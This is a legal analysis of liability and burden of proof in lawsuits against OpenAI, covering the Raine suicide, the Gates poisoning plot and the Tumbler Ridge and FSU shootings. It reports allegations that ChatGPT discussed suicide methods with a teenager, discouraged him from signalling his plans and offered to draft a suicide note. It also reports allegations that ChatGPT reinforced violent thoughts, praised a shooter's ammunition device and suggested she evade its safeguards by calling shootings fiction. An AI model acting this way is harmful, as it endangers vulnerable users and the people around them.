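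In a federal suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Families suing over a 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, allege that OpenAI's staff had reviewed the attacker's account months earlier, according to Edelson PC (2026), the law firm representing them. Under the ordinary rules, the claimants in both suits must prove what the company knew or should have known, which protects a developer that had no warning.

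The user's better knowledge is a weaker argument for the ordinary rules than it first appears. Those rules already make the developer prove the user's fault, the issue the user knows most about. Some people also tell a chatbot things they have told nobody else. When such a user dies, the developer may know more about his state of mind than his family does.

### The allegations in *Raine v. OpenAI*

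Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. That August his parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. They later expanded their allegations in Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, which contains seven claims. Two are for strict product liability and two are for negligence, with each pair covering defective design and failure to warn. The other three are for unfair competition, wrongful death, and losses that Adam could have sued over had he lived.

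According to his parents, Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for schoolwork. Over the following months and thousands of chats, the chatbot became his closest confidant. By January 2025 it was discussing methods of suicide with him. He later uploaded photographs of injuries from previous attempts, and it continued the conversation. When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans so someone would stop him, it urged him not to leave one. Five days before he died, it offered to draft a suicide note.

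The parents' case on breach relies heavily on two changes to OpenAI's instructions for the model. They allege that ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm. On 8 May 2024, five days before launching its GPT-4o model, OpenAI allegedly instructed ChatGPT to "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood" and never to leave the conversation. On 12 February 2025, they allege, OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of prohibited content and instructed the model to take extra care instead. Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, and messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold.

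The parents say OpenAI made both changes to keep users engaged. They also allege that its systems tracked Adam's decline and that the company could have stopped the conversations. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they point out that OpenAI already used such controls to block requests for copyrighted material.

The parents could quote Adam's conversations from the start. But they need OpenAI's documents and its employees' testimony to prove why the company changed its instructions and whether anyone saw the warnings its systems recorded.

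### OpenAI's answer and who must prove it

OpenAI filed an answer in November 2025 that denied the allegations generally and raised defences including comparative fault, misuse and Section 230, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen's Suicide*. Section 230 is the federal law that shields online services from liability for content other people post. The company said ChatGPT had urged Adam more than 100 times to seek help.

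OpenAI also blamed Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, as quoted in *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. OpenAI's terms of use require parental consent for users under 18 and prohibit using the chatbot for suicide or self-harm. Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* adds that OpenAI relied on a clause limiting its liability and on Adam's statements that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT.

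The parents' lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", as Carrier Management (2025) reported.

California law divides the burden of proof on these points as follows.

| Disputed point | Who must prove it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI was negligent, and its negligence was a substantial factor in Adam's death | The parents |
| The design was defective because its risks outweighed its benefits (strict liability) | The parents must prove that the design was a substantial factor in the harm; OpenAI must then prove that the benefits outweighed the risks |
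| Adam was partly at fault | OpenAI |
| Unforeseeable misuse was the sole cause | OpenAI |
| Adam's act was a superseding cause | OpenAI |
| The terms of use limit OpenAI's liability | OpenAI |
| Section 230 protects OpenAI | OpenAI |

OpenAI can cite Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts to dispute causation, which his parents must prove. If it uses the same history to argue that he was at fault, it must persuade the jury that he failed to take the care expected of someone of his age, intelligence, knowledge and experience.

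The line between causation and superseding cause is especially unclear in suicide cases. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeal court held that a negligent defendant could be liable if its conduct had caused an uncontrollable impulse to commit suicide, but not if the person understood the act and could have stopped himself. A judge could make the parents prove such an impulse as part of causation, or make OpenAI prove its absence as part of superseding cause. Either way, much of the evidence on Adam's state of mind would be in the transcripts.

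Breach of the terms of use is not a separate defence to negligence. OpenAI can present it as evidence that Adam was careless or misused the product, but the same terms weaken its claim that the misuse was unforeseeable, because a company that prohibits a use has evidently thought of it. The limitation clause is also vulnerable because Adam's parents may be able to cancel the contract. California generally allows minors to cancel their contracts, and if a minor dies, his heirs can do so.

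OpenAI has also argued that ChatGPT is a service, to which strict product liability does not apply. If that argument succeeds, the parents would keep their negligence claims but lose the rule that makes a manufacturer justify its design. The ordinary burdens of proof therefore differ by type of claim, and the defendant in a California product case already bears one of the most important.

No court has yet applied these burdens at a trial in *Raine*. On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate the suit with 11 others. OpenAI supported the petition, while the Raines and one other claimant objected. His order stayed the cases until a coordinating judge took over, but the parties still had to discuss unresolved discovery requests. By 1 December 2026 the group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, and the product-or-service question was still in dispute,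 according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

### The defence that California removed

California's Assembly Bill 316, a statute that took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. They may not argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

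If an AI agent deletes a customer's files while carrying out a different task, AB 316 bars the developer from arguing that the company is not responsible because the agent acted independently and no employee chose or predicted the deletion. The customer must still prove the elements of the claim, including the developer's negligence if that is the basis of the suit.

AB 316 expressly preserves other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and lets a defendant present evidence of the comparative fault of any other person or entity. None of the main defences reported in *Raine* depends on ChatGPT having acted autonomously, so the statute would leave them available even if it applied to a death that occurred before it took effect.

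Supporters of the ordinary rules can cite AB 316 as a narrow reform that removed one unattractive defence without shifting the burden of proof. But the legislature's decision to leave the burden alone is weak evidence that it considered the present allocation fair, because the statute deals with what a defendant may argue. A claimant can still lose for lack of the defendant's records.

### The alleged murder plot in North Carolina

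James Gates's suit may not raise North Carolina's harsh contributory negligence rule, even though he is from that state. Gates alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to kill him, but he did not take part in the conversations, and he sued in San Francisco Superior Court. Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT helped his wife plan to kill him* reports the court and dates the filing to 5 November 2026, but Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, had already listed the complaint among those filed on 14 October. They also reported that the lawyers behind that group of suits expected them to join the coordinated proceeding that includes *Raine*.

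Gates fell violently ill and months later, in September 2025, found a handwritten list of substances and doses. The list began with the instructions "clear all convos" and "log out of chat GPT". He alleges that the chatbot had reinforced his wife's false beliefs about him and answered her questions about a poisonous plant after she presented them as self-protection. Prosecutors charged her with attempted murder but dropped the case in April 2026 for insufficient evidence. OpenAI says it banned the user and gave information to the police.

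Suing in California does not guarantee that California law will apply. When two states' laws differ, a California court asks whether each state has an interest in applying its own law and, if both do, which state's interest would be impaired more by applying the other state's law. North Carolina has an interest in the alleged poisoning of one of its residents, and California has an interest in the conduct of a company based there.

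Contributory negligence probably would not bar Gates's claim under either state's law. The reported facts do not suggest that he was careless. He found the list months after he became ill, so nothing he did in response could have contributed to the illness. His wife's alleged conduct does not count as his. If OpenAI did find evidence of carelessness by Gates, it could defeat a negligence claim under North Carolina law, subject to last clear chance, but would only reduce his damages under California law.

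The choice of law matters more for strict liability and for how much each defendant can be made to pay. North Carolina does not recognise strict liability in tort for defective products, so Gates would lose any such claim under its law. But it generally allows an injured person to collect the full damages from any one of several wrongdoers. California allows that for economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages, but limits each defendant to its own share of non-economic losses, such as pain and distress.

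Suppose Gates has economic losses of $400,000 and non-economic losses of $600,000, and a jury finds his wife 80 per cent responsible and OpenAI 20 per cent. Under California law he could collect $520,000 from OpenAI, which is all of the economic losses and a fifth of the rest. Under North Carolina law he could collect the full $1 million if he proved negligence.

OpenAI could also argue that her alleged crime was a superseding cause. The transcripts would be central to whether OpenAI had reason to expect such a crime, and they might support either side. She is alleged to have presented herself as a potential victim, but also to have asked whether the poison would show up in an autopsy. Even if the burden of proof on negligence moved to OpenAI, Gates would still have to prove that he was poisoned, which is difficult after prosecutors abandoned their case for lack of evidence.

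### Choosing which records to produce

The ordinary rules have a weakness when the developer tries to prove the user's fault. The developer must draw its evidence from records it controls, so it can select the ones that help. It could show the jury every message recommending a crisis line and leave out the safety scores that should have prompted it to suspend the account. If the records as a whole would hurt its case, it could drop the comparative-fault defence and rely on the claimant's failure to prove negligence.

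In *Raine*, OpenAI was the first to accuse the other side of using evidence selectively. It said the parents had quoted only parts of Adam's chats, and that it had given the court the complete transcripts under seal, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*. Complete transcripts would let the parents check whether the warnings came at the moments that mattered, but would not show what OpenAI's monitoring systems recorded about Adam's messages or whether an employee saw them.

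The best reply is that the parents can use discovery to demand the safety scores, staff reviews and testing records, whether or not OpenAI wants to use them. They can also question its employees under oath, and a judge can penalise the company for withholding documents. If OpenAI introduces part of a conversation at trial, California's evidence rules allow the parents to introduce the rest of it on the same subject. Even if OpenAI dropped the comparative-fault defence, the parents could still seek records relevant to its negligence.

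OpenAI also needs discovery from the parents. They may have Adam's devices, medical and school records, and messages to friends, all of which could bear on causation. If the burden of proof on causation moved to OpenAI, the company would have to prove its case partly with evidence the family holds. Access to evidence is unequal, but the inequality does not favour the developer on every issue.

Claimants can sue before they have all the evidence. The Raines made many of their allegations about OpenAI "upon information and belief", meaning that they believed them but lacked personal knowledge. They also sued up to ten unidentified employees, who they allege helped bypass safety testing, and reserved the right to name them later. Coordination should make the search cheaper, because claimants can share the work of getting and reading what their lawyers expect to be "terabytes" of data.

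But *Raine* is a favourable case for this reply. The parents had many of the conversations, a law firm that takes such cases for a share of any award, and dozens of other claimants seeking similar records. Someone who had deleted the chat and was suing alone over a $20,000 injury would have none of those advantages, and might not be able to pay an expert to interpret the logs.

Discovery also cannot produce evidence that nobody created. If a developer never checked conversations for signs of danger, it has no results to disclose. The claimant can argue that failing to check was itself negligent, but must still prove that a reasonable system would have detected the danger in time and that acting on it would probably have prevented the harm.

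## The case for liability of a developer that had the last opportunity to act

A developer sometimes learns that a person is in danger, has the means to intervene and does nothing. One could argue that it should then pay for the harm, even if a user made the first mistake. No court or scholar appears to have applied last clear chance to an AI developer, so the argument relies on an analogy with the old road and railway cases.

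### A careless user in growing danger

Suppose a man in North Carolina asks a chatbot which supplement to take for insomnia. It recommends one at a dangerous daily dose, and he takes it without reading the label. On day 5 he mentions a tremor, and an automated filter flags the conversation. On day 7 an employee reads it, recognises the signs of poisoning and leaves it in a queue for routine follow-up. By day 14 the man is too confused to understand what is happening to him, and on day 21 he collapses.

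If the developer proves that the plaintiff was careless to ignore the label, the plaintiff recovers nothing unless he can prove last clear chance. He must first show that he was in danger and could not escape. He can show this for the period from day 14, because by then the poison had taken away his ability to protect himself. Before then he could have stopped at any time, so he was closer to the inattentive walker on the railway track.

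He must also show that the developer knew of the danger or should have discovered it. An employee read the conversation, which probably proves that the developer knew, since courts generally treat what employees learn in the course of their work as known to the company. Without the employee, the man would have only the filter's flag, and he could argue that a company with a filter for dangerous conversations should have known what the filter found. Proving that would be enough for a helpless claimant, but an inattentive one in Virginia or under the second Restatement has to prove actual knowledge. It is unclear whether a score that no human read would count as actual knowledge.

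After the employee read the conversation, the developer had two weeks to correct the advice, display a warning, or stop the conversation and tell the man to see a doctor. A train driver, by comparison, has a few seconds to brake. But many conversations turn dangerous within minutes, as in the drain case, and no employee could intervene in time. Only an automated control could, and the parties would then dispute whether it worked.

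Finally, the failure to act must have been careless. The developer might show that the employee had thousands of flagged conversations to read that week and dealt first with those that looked more urgent. The man would need the developer's staffing records and review instructions to answer that.

If he proves all this, he recovers in full in North Carolina. In California the same evidence would only increase the developer's share of the fault.

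### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

The best-known claim that an AI company missed a chance to prevent harm concerns shootings in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). About two dozen other people were injured.

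OpenAI has acknowledged that it banned Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025, eight months before the shooting. Before the first lawsuit (The Associated Press, *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting*, 2026), it told reporters that it had considered alerting the police but had not done so. Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept using the chatbot. OpenAI says it did not know about that account until after the shooting (Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026).

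The claimants allege that OpenAI's automated systems flagged the first account for "gun violence activity and planning". Its Intelligence and Investigations team then allegedly found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), Canada's national police force. According to the complaints, company leaders overruled the team and closed the account instead.

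Complaints filed in September accuse OpenAI of making a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities, according to Claims Journal. They blame the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, though they make the allegation about Lehane himself partly on information and belief. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the decision and denied that public relations played any part, Bond reported.

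In April 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to the community that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", as quoted in NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026). In that apology he confirmed that OpenAI had not alerted law enforcement, but he did not concede that the law required it to or that an alert would have prevented the shooting.

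| What the argument needs | What OpenAI has acknowledged | What the claimants allege |
|---|---|---|
| People in danger | The account was concerning enough to ban | Safety staff found a credible threat of gun violence |
| Knowledge | It considered alerting police, but did not know of the second account before the shooting | Staff recommended alerting the RCMP |
| Time and means | It banned the account eight months before the shooting | One telephone call could have prevented the attack |
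| Careless failure to act | It did not alert police, and Altman apologised for that | Leaders put the company's reputation before safety |

### The suits and OpenAI's motions

The parents of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old whom the shooter critically wounded, filed the first suit in March 2026, in the British Columbia Supreme Court. Seven suits followed in April in federal court in San Francisco, including one on Maya's behalf. They accuse OpenAI of negligence, supplying a defective product, and aiding and abetting the shooting.

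On 2 September, students, teachers and a principal who had been at the school filed 30 more suits, bringing the total to 37, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

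The province announced its own federal suit in San Francisco on 21 September. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, quotes the suit's central claim: "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said it sued in the United States because OpenAI had made the decision there. Officials say any money would go to the community, including towards a new school.

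OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of the victims' suits, mainly because it thinks they belong in British Columbia. In its motions, it argues that the shooting involves local policing, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). McIntyre (2026) reported in November, in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, that OpenAI has also argued that conversations with AI deserve the same free-speech protection as books and video games.

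The free-speech argument is stronger against a claim that ChatGPT encouraged violence, which seeks damages for what the chatbot wrote, than against a claim about the failure to call the police, which concerns a decision by OpenAI's managers.

Press reports up to 5 December 2026 mention no ruling on dismissal. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of most of the shooter's chat logs on 3 December. If she sends the cases to Canada, she may never decide whether OpenAI had a duty to act. If she decides that question on a motion to dismiss, she will assume that the facts alleged in the complaints are true, so the claimants can defeat the motion without OpenAI's internal records.

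### Claimants with no fault of their own

Last clear chance does not fit these suits neatly. Nobody suggests that the students and teachers were careless, so they would not need the rule even in North Carolina. The main disputes are whether OpenAI owed them a duty and whether its failure to act caused their injuries.

The province is the only claimant whose own conduct might matter. If OpenAI proved that provincial bodies had carelessly missed warnings about the shooter, it could ask the court to reduce the province's damages. The province could not use last clear chance to avoid that reduction, because California has abolished the rule and British Columbia's Negligence Act divides the loss even when one party had a later opportunity to avoid it.

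Salmond's strict version made the person with the last opportunity solely liable. This might help OpenAI, because eight months passed between the ban and the shooting, and OpenAI could look for a police officer, doctor or school official who had a later chance to intervene. Modern negligence law avoids this result because it can hold several careless parties liable for the same harm.

The missed opportunity could still affect how much OpenAI pays. Under section 14 of the third Restatement's volume on apportionment, a defendant that is liable for failing to protect someone from a specific risk of intentional violence owes the attacker's share of the damages as well as its own. Suppose a survivor suffers $1 million of distress and the jury assigns 90 per cent of the responsibility to the shooter and 10 per cent to the developer. The developer would owe the whole $1 million under section 14,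 but only its own share of $100,000 in California.

### The duty to protect other people

People generally have no legal duty to protect strangers from someone else. A customer who overhears a threat in a bar can legally go home without warning anyone. The Tumbler Ridge claimants therefore need a reason for the law to treat OpenAI differently from that customer.

One argument for liability is that OpenAI helped to create the danger. The complaint filed for Maya alleges that GPT-4o was built to "accept, reinforce, and elaborate users' violent thoughts", according to NPR. Judge Corley has described ChatGPT's responses to the shooter as a central issue. *Mother Jones* reported, according to The Canadian Press, that the chatbot praised an ammunition device the shooter had made and suggested she get past its safeguards by describing shootings as fictional.

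If that is true, OpenAI looks much less like a bystander and might owe the ordinary duty to take care over risks it creates. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software Group* (2019), a federal appeals court held that the operator of a social network owed no duty to a user who bought tainted heroin through it, because the site's neutral features had not created the risk. A chatbot writes its own replies, so its developer would find it harder to rely on *Dyroff*. But this argument would make OpenAI liable for what its product did, whether or not it later had a chance to call the police.

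The other reason would be a special relationship between OpenAI and the user. The leading case is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at a university hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist that he planned to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. According to her parents' complaint, the psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They held him briefly and released him after he promised to stay away from her. The psychologist's superior then ordered no further steps to confine him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her about two months after revealing his plan.

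The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The same duty applies if a therapist meeting the standards of the profession would have determined this. Depending on the facts, the therapist might have to warn the victim or call the police.

The Tumbler Ridge allegations are similar. In both cases a specialist reportedly recognised a threat and wanted the police involved, but a superior stopped the matter going further. OpenAI also had a team to investigate threats and could cut off the user's access.

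But a therapist knows the patient, has training in mental illness and has taken on responsibility for treatment. OpenAI's staff had probably never met the account holder. The California Supreme Court has been cautious about extending such duties, as it was with the pastors in *Nally*.

Another difficulty for the claimants is that *Tarasoff* involved an identifiable victim. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a violent young offender who had said he would kill a child in the neighbourhood, and he killed one within a day. The same court held that the county had no duty to warn, because he had threatened nobody in particular. California's statute on therapists' liability also requires a serious threat against a "reasonably identifiable" victim. OpenAI will rely on these limits if the shooter never named the school or anyone in it. The claimants could answer that police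 can investigate a threat without knowing who the intended victims are.

The claimants could also argue that OpenAI took on a duty by setting up a team to investigate threats. Under section 324A of the second Restatement, someone who undertakes a service to protect others can be liable for doing it carelessly. The claimant normally has to show that the carelessness increased the danger or that someone relied on the service. Residents of Tumbler Ridge would struggle to prove reliance because they knew nothing about the review.

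Canadian law might apply instead, since the shooting happened in Canada. In *Childs v. Desormeaux* (2006), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the hosts of a private party owed no duty to a woman injured by a guest who drove home drunk. The court distinguished the hosts from bars, which profit from selling alcohol and can more easily monitor how much customers drink. A company that sells access to a chatbot and monitors conversations is more like a bar than a private host, although it has hundreds of millions of customers, far more than any bar.

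Abungu (2026) proposes in the *Journal of Tort Law* that courts simplify the question of duty in AI cases by settling it through clear categories that favour claimants, and examine foreseeability in detail when they consider breach and causation. That would let more suits proceed while protecting a developer that had no warning.

Ramakrishnan proposes a wider duty when a model causes economic or emotional injury by behaving much as a serious human wrongdoer would. This duty could help people who saw the shooting but were not physically injured, if they prove that ChatGPT encouraged the shooting. It would not cover the failure to call the police, because people made that decision.

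### OpenAI's reply in the Florida State University case

The duty to warn is also in dispute over the shooting at Florida State University on 17 April 2025. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. A survivor, Reese Gourley, has filed a separate suit (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*).

OpenAI replies that it could not have known of the plan and that it had no duty to warn. If it could not have known, the claim fails on foreseeability, and OpenAI had no meaningful last opportunity to act. Even if it could have known, it could still win on duty. Florida law favours it on that question because a state appeal court refused to follow *Tarasoff* in *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991). The court doubted that psychiatrists could reliably predict violence and noted that they do not control patients who live at home.

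The widow has a better argument if ChatGPT's replies made the attack more likely, because Florida courts recognise a duty when a defendant's own conduct creates a foreseeable risk to others. According to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, OpenAI has raised the First Amendment in this case too, and the widow contends that the amendment does not protect the company's conduct.

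OpenAI cannot easily say the same about Tumbler Ridge, because it had reviewed and closed the shooter's account. It could argue that its staff found the account troubling but did not foresee an attack eight months later, and that its rule was to notify the police of an "imminent and credible" risk. The claimants allege that OpenAI's own investigators thought the threat serious enough to report. The investigators' written assessment, if one survives, may be the most important document in the case.

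### Whether a call would have prevented the shooting

The province says one telephone call "could have" prevented the shooting. To win damages for negligence, claimants must normally show that the call probably would have prevented it.

Suppose the RCMP would have had an 80 per cent chance of investigating a report made in June 2025, a 70 per cent chance of finding grounds to act if they investigated, and a 60 per cent chance of preventing an attack the following February if they acted. Each step is more likely than not, but the chance of all three is only about 34 per cent, so on these invented figures the claim fails however careless OpenAI was.

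The comparison with a train driver is weakest here, because the driver can apply the brake himself, while a developer that reports a user depends on other people to act. OpenAI had plenty of time to call the police during the eight months, but the shooter would also have had time to evade any police response.

Much of the evidence on causation is also outside OpenAI's control. According to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026), OpenAI says in its motion that police officers, mental-health providers and school officials are in British Columbia, beyond a California court's power to compel them. The point is sound, though OpenAI has an obvious interest in making it. OpenAI's records can show what it knew, but the RCMP and other local bodies know more about what a warning would have achieved.

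The claimants might find it easier to prove causation by showing that the chatbot's replies contributed to the attack, for example by helping the shooter prepare or strengthening her resolve. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told NPR that the cause of an atrocity is often unclear. The transcripts might show what she asked for and received, but not whether she would have carried out the attack without the replies.

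OpenAI could also call the shooter's crime a superseding cause. *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*, a 2017 law review article, predicts that another person's later act will usually reduce an AI developer's share of liability without removing it. That outcome seems especially likely when the developer had already flagged the account for the same kind of violence.

### False alarms

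Very few people who write to a chatbot about violence are planning to commit it. Some are writing novels or asking about the news, and others are angry and will calm down. A developer that reported them all would overwhelm the police and frighten many harmless people.

Suppose 10 of a chatbot's 100 million users are planning an attack. A filter flags nine of them, but it also flags one in 10,000 of the others, which adds 10,000 false alarms. Fewer than one flag in 1,000 is genuine. Staff then review the flags and keep eight of the nine genuine cases and 100 of the false ones. About 7 per cent of the accounts still flagged belong to someone planning an attack.

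Judges often decide whether a precaution was reasonable by comparing its cost with the harm it would be expected to prevent. Suppose a report to the police costs $50,000, counting police time and the distress to an innocent user, and has a 20 per cent chance of stopping a genuine attack that would do $100 million of harm. A report prevents about $18,000 of expected harm if only the filter has flagged the account, so it isn't worth making at that stage, but about $1.5 million if staff have reviewed the account and still consider it a threat.

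The real figures could be very different, but the example shows why the objection is strong against a duty to report every flag and much weaker against a duty to act on the advice of trained reviewers. The claimants in the Tumbler Ridge suits rely on the second duty.

California courts already vary the duty to prevent crime according to how burdensome the precaution is. In *Ann M. v. Pacific Plaza Shopping Center* (1993), the state's Supreme Court held that a shopping centre did not have to hire security guards without strong reason to expect violence. In *Morris v. De La Torre* (2005), restaurant employees allegedly watched a man take a knife from the kitchen to attack people outside and did not call the police. The same court held that the restaurant owed an injured man a duty to call them. Both businesses had a special relationship with the people on their premises, but OpenAI had no such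 relationship with the students at Tumbler Ridge. The cases are therefore better guidance on what a reasonable developer should do than on whether it owes strangers a duty.

### Privacy

People tell chatbots things they would not want a company's staff to read, let alone the police. If they expect to be reported, they may stop asking for help. A visit from armed officers could also be dangerous for someone in a mental-health crisis.

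In *Tarasoff*, therapists raised a similar objection, arguing that patients would not speak freely if their therapists might warn others. The court thought that public safety outweighed confidentiality once someone was in danger. But a developer may scan everyone's conversations, while a therapist judges one patient at a time, which is a good reason to require a serious threat before the developer's staff contact the police.

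OpenAI cannot easily argue that privacy rules out all reporting, because its policy is to report imminent and credible risks. Kwon says its teams try to identify signs of violence while protecting users' privacy. The dispute is about where to set the threshold for reporting and whether staff applied it carefully.

The federal Stored Communications Act may also restrict what a company can hand over. It limits disclosure of users' electronic communications, although OpenAI has not persuaded Judge Corley that it covers ChatGPT. If the Act does apply, it has an exception for emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury. The exception refers to American authorities, so a company might have to go through the FBI to reach a foreign police force.

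A developer can take some precautions without revealing anything to outsiders, such as stopping the model from discussing weapons with a particular user, directing the user to a crisis service, or checking whether a banned user has returned. A claimant who argues that the developer should have taken these precautions avoids much of the privacy objection, but must still show that they would have prevented the attack.

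### Whether closing the account was enough

OpenAI closed the shooter's first account, which removed her access to a chatbot that might have encouraged her. A reasonable company might think its responsibility ended there. On this view, OpenAI used the opportunity it had, and she got around the precaution by opening another account.

The claimants can reply that the danger came from the user herself, and closing her account did nothing to stop her from attacking anyone. If OpenAI's staff believed that she threatened real people, the ban protected the company's service more than it protected the public. It may also have taken away OpenAI's best means of watching her. This strengthens the case for telling someone who could keep watch, though it doesn't make the ban a mistake.

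The second account may have given OpenAI another opportunity to act. Maryland courts, which require a fresh opportunity under last clear chance, would presumably look for an event like this. But OpenAI says it did not know about the account, so the claimants would have to show that it should have known. They could ask whether she reused an email address, telephone number, payment card or device, and whether OpenAI checked for any of these.

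OpenAI connected the two accounts after the shooting, when it told the police about them. The claimants have good reason to ask how it did so. The connection does not prove that OpenAI could have found the second account earlier, because after the shooting it knew whom to look for. But if a simple comparison with the banned account would have been enough, OpenAI would find it hard to explain why nobody had made one in the previous eight months.

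### A developer that never looked

If liability required actual knowledge, a rival company with no filter and no review team would be less exposed to liability than OpenAI, because it would have no flag, staff recommendation or decision that could be used against it. Developers would then have a reason not to monitor.

Under the reasoning in *Loach*, the railway case about the defective brake, a developer that carelessly failed to monitor could not defend itself by saying that it never saw the danger. American courts have been reluctant to follow *Loach*, but that matters less when the plaintiff is a bystander. She has no carelessness of her own to excuse, so she can simply argue that the failure to monitor was negligent.

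She would still have to show that a reasonable developer would have monitored. Every railway knew that a car needed brakes, but there is less agreement about what an AI company must check. *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) would help her. Two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the federal appeal court held the owners liable anyway, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Large AI companies already use automated filters, so a developer of similar size would have trouble explaining why it had none.

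A small company, or one that had promised business customers not to read their data, might have a better excuse for not monitoring. A claimant who proves that the company should have monitored must still show what a filter would have flagged, what staff would have decided and what the police would have done. If the company kept no transcripts, she may not even be able to show what the filter would have read.

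Under *Loach*, a claimant could compare publishing a model's weights, after which the developer cannot monitor how the model is used, to sending out a railway car without brakes. The railway was careless to run the car in that condition, but publishing weights has benefits, since it lets researchers study a model and small companies build on it. The claimant would therefore have to prove that publishing this particular model was unreasonable, given what the developer knew about its dangers at the time.

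## The case for courts moving the burden to the party that holds the evidence

A claimant who accuses a developer of failing to monitor its chatbot may have no way to show what monitoring would have found. Judges have dealt with missing evidence since at least the eighteenth century. When one party caused the evidence to be missing, or could supply it more easily, they have sometimes made that party bear more of the risk. The weakest tool lets a jury infer that a missing record would have hurt that party's case, and the strongest makes the defendant disprove part of the claim. Courts can use these tools without new legislation.

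### Facts that only the other side knows

Lawyers who want to move the burden often cite the maxim that a party need not prove facts peculiarly within its opponent's knowledge. The US Supreme Court relied on it in *Campbell v. United States* (1961), a bank robbery case. The defendants wanted an FBI report of an interview with a government witness, but were entitled to it only if it recorded the witness's own statement. The trial judge refused to make the government produce the agent who had conducted the interview. The Supreme Court held this was unfair because the defendants could not know how the agent had written the report.

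A claimant could invoke the maxim that the party with better knowledge of the facts must prove them, since the developer holds its own safety scores and staff reviews. But if courts applied the maxim literally, they would reverse the burden of proof in most negligence cases, because defendants nearly always know more about their own conduct. A driver knows whether he was looking at his phone, for example, but the pedestrian he hit must still prove that he was.

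In *Schaffer v. Weast*, a dispute over a disabled boy's schooling, Justice O'Connor accepted that school districts have a natural advantage in information. But she refused to move the burden to them, quoting an 1832 decision that called the rule placing the burden on the party with knowledge of the facts "far from being universal". Congress had already reduced the districts' advantage by giving parents the right to see the school's records and obtain an independent expert evaluation.

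*Schaffer* interpreted a federal education statute, so it doesn't bind state courts in tort cases. Its reasoning is still useful because it makes the strength of the maxim depend on whether the claimant has another way to learn the facts. A person suing an AI developer has to fight for the records in discovery and pay for his own expert, so he has a better argument than the parents in *Schaffer* did. But the argument rests only on fairness, and courts have generally preferred narrower rules that require more than unequal knowledge.

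### Presuming the worst about missing evidence

In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop to learn what it was. The goldsmith's apprentice pretended to weigh it, took out the stones and returned the empty socket. The boy sued the goldsmith but could not prove what the stones were worth. The chief justice told the jury that unless the goldsmith produced the jewel and showed that it was not of the finest quality, they should "presume the strongest against him". The jury awarded the value of the best jewel that would have fitted the socket.

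This is an early example of an adverse inference. It covered only the value of the stones, and the boy still had to prove that the goldsmith was responsible for taking them. Modern inferences are usually weaker, because the judge tells jurors only that they may assume the missing evidence was unfavourable, and the claimant still bears the burden of persuasion.

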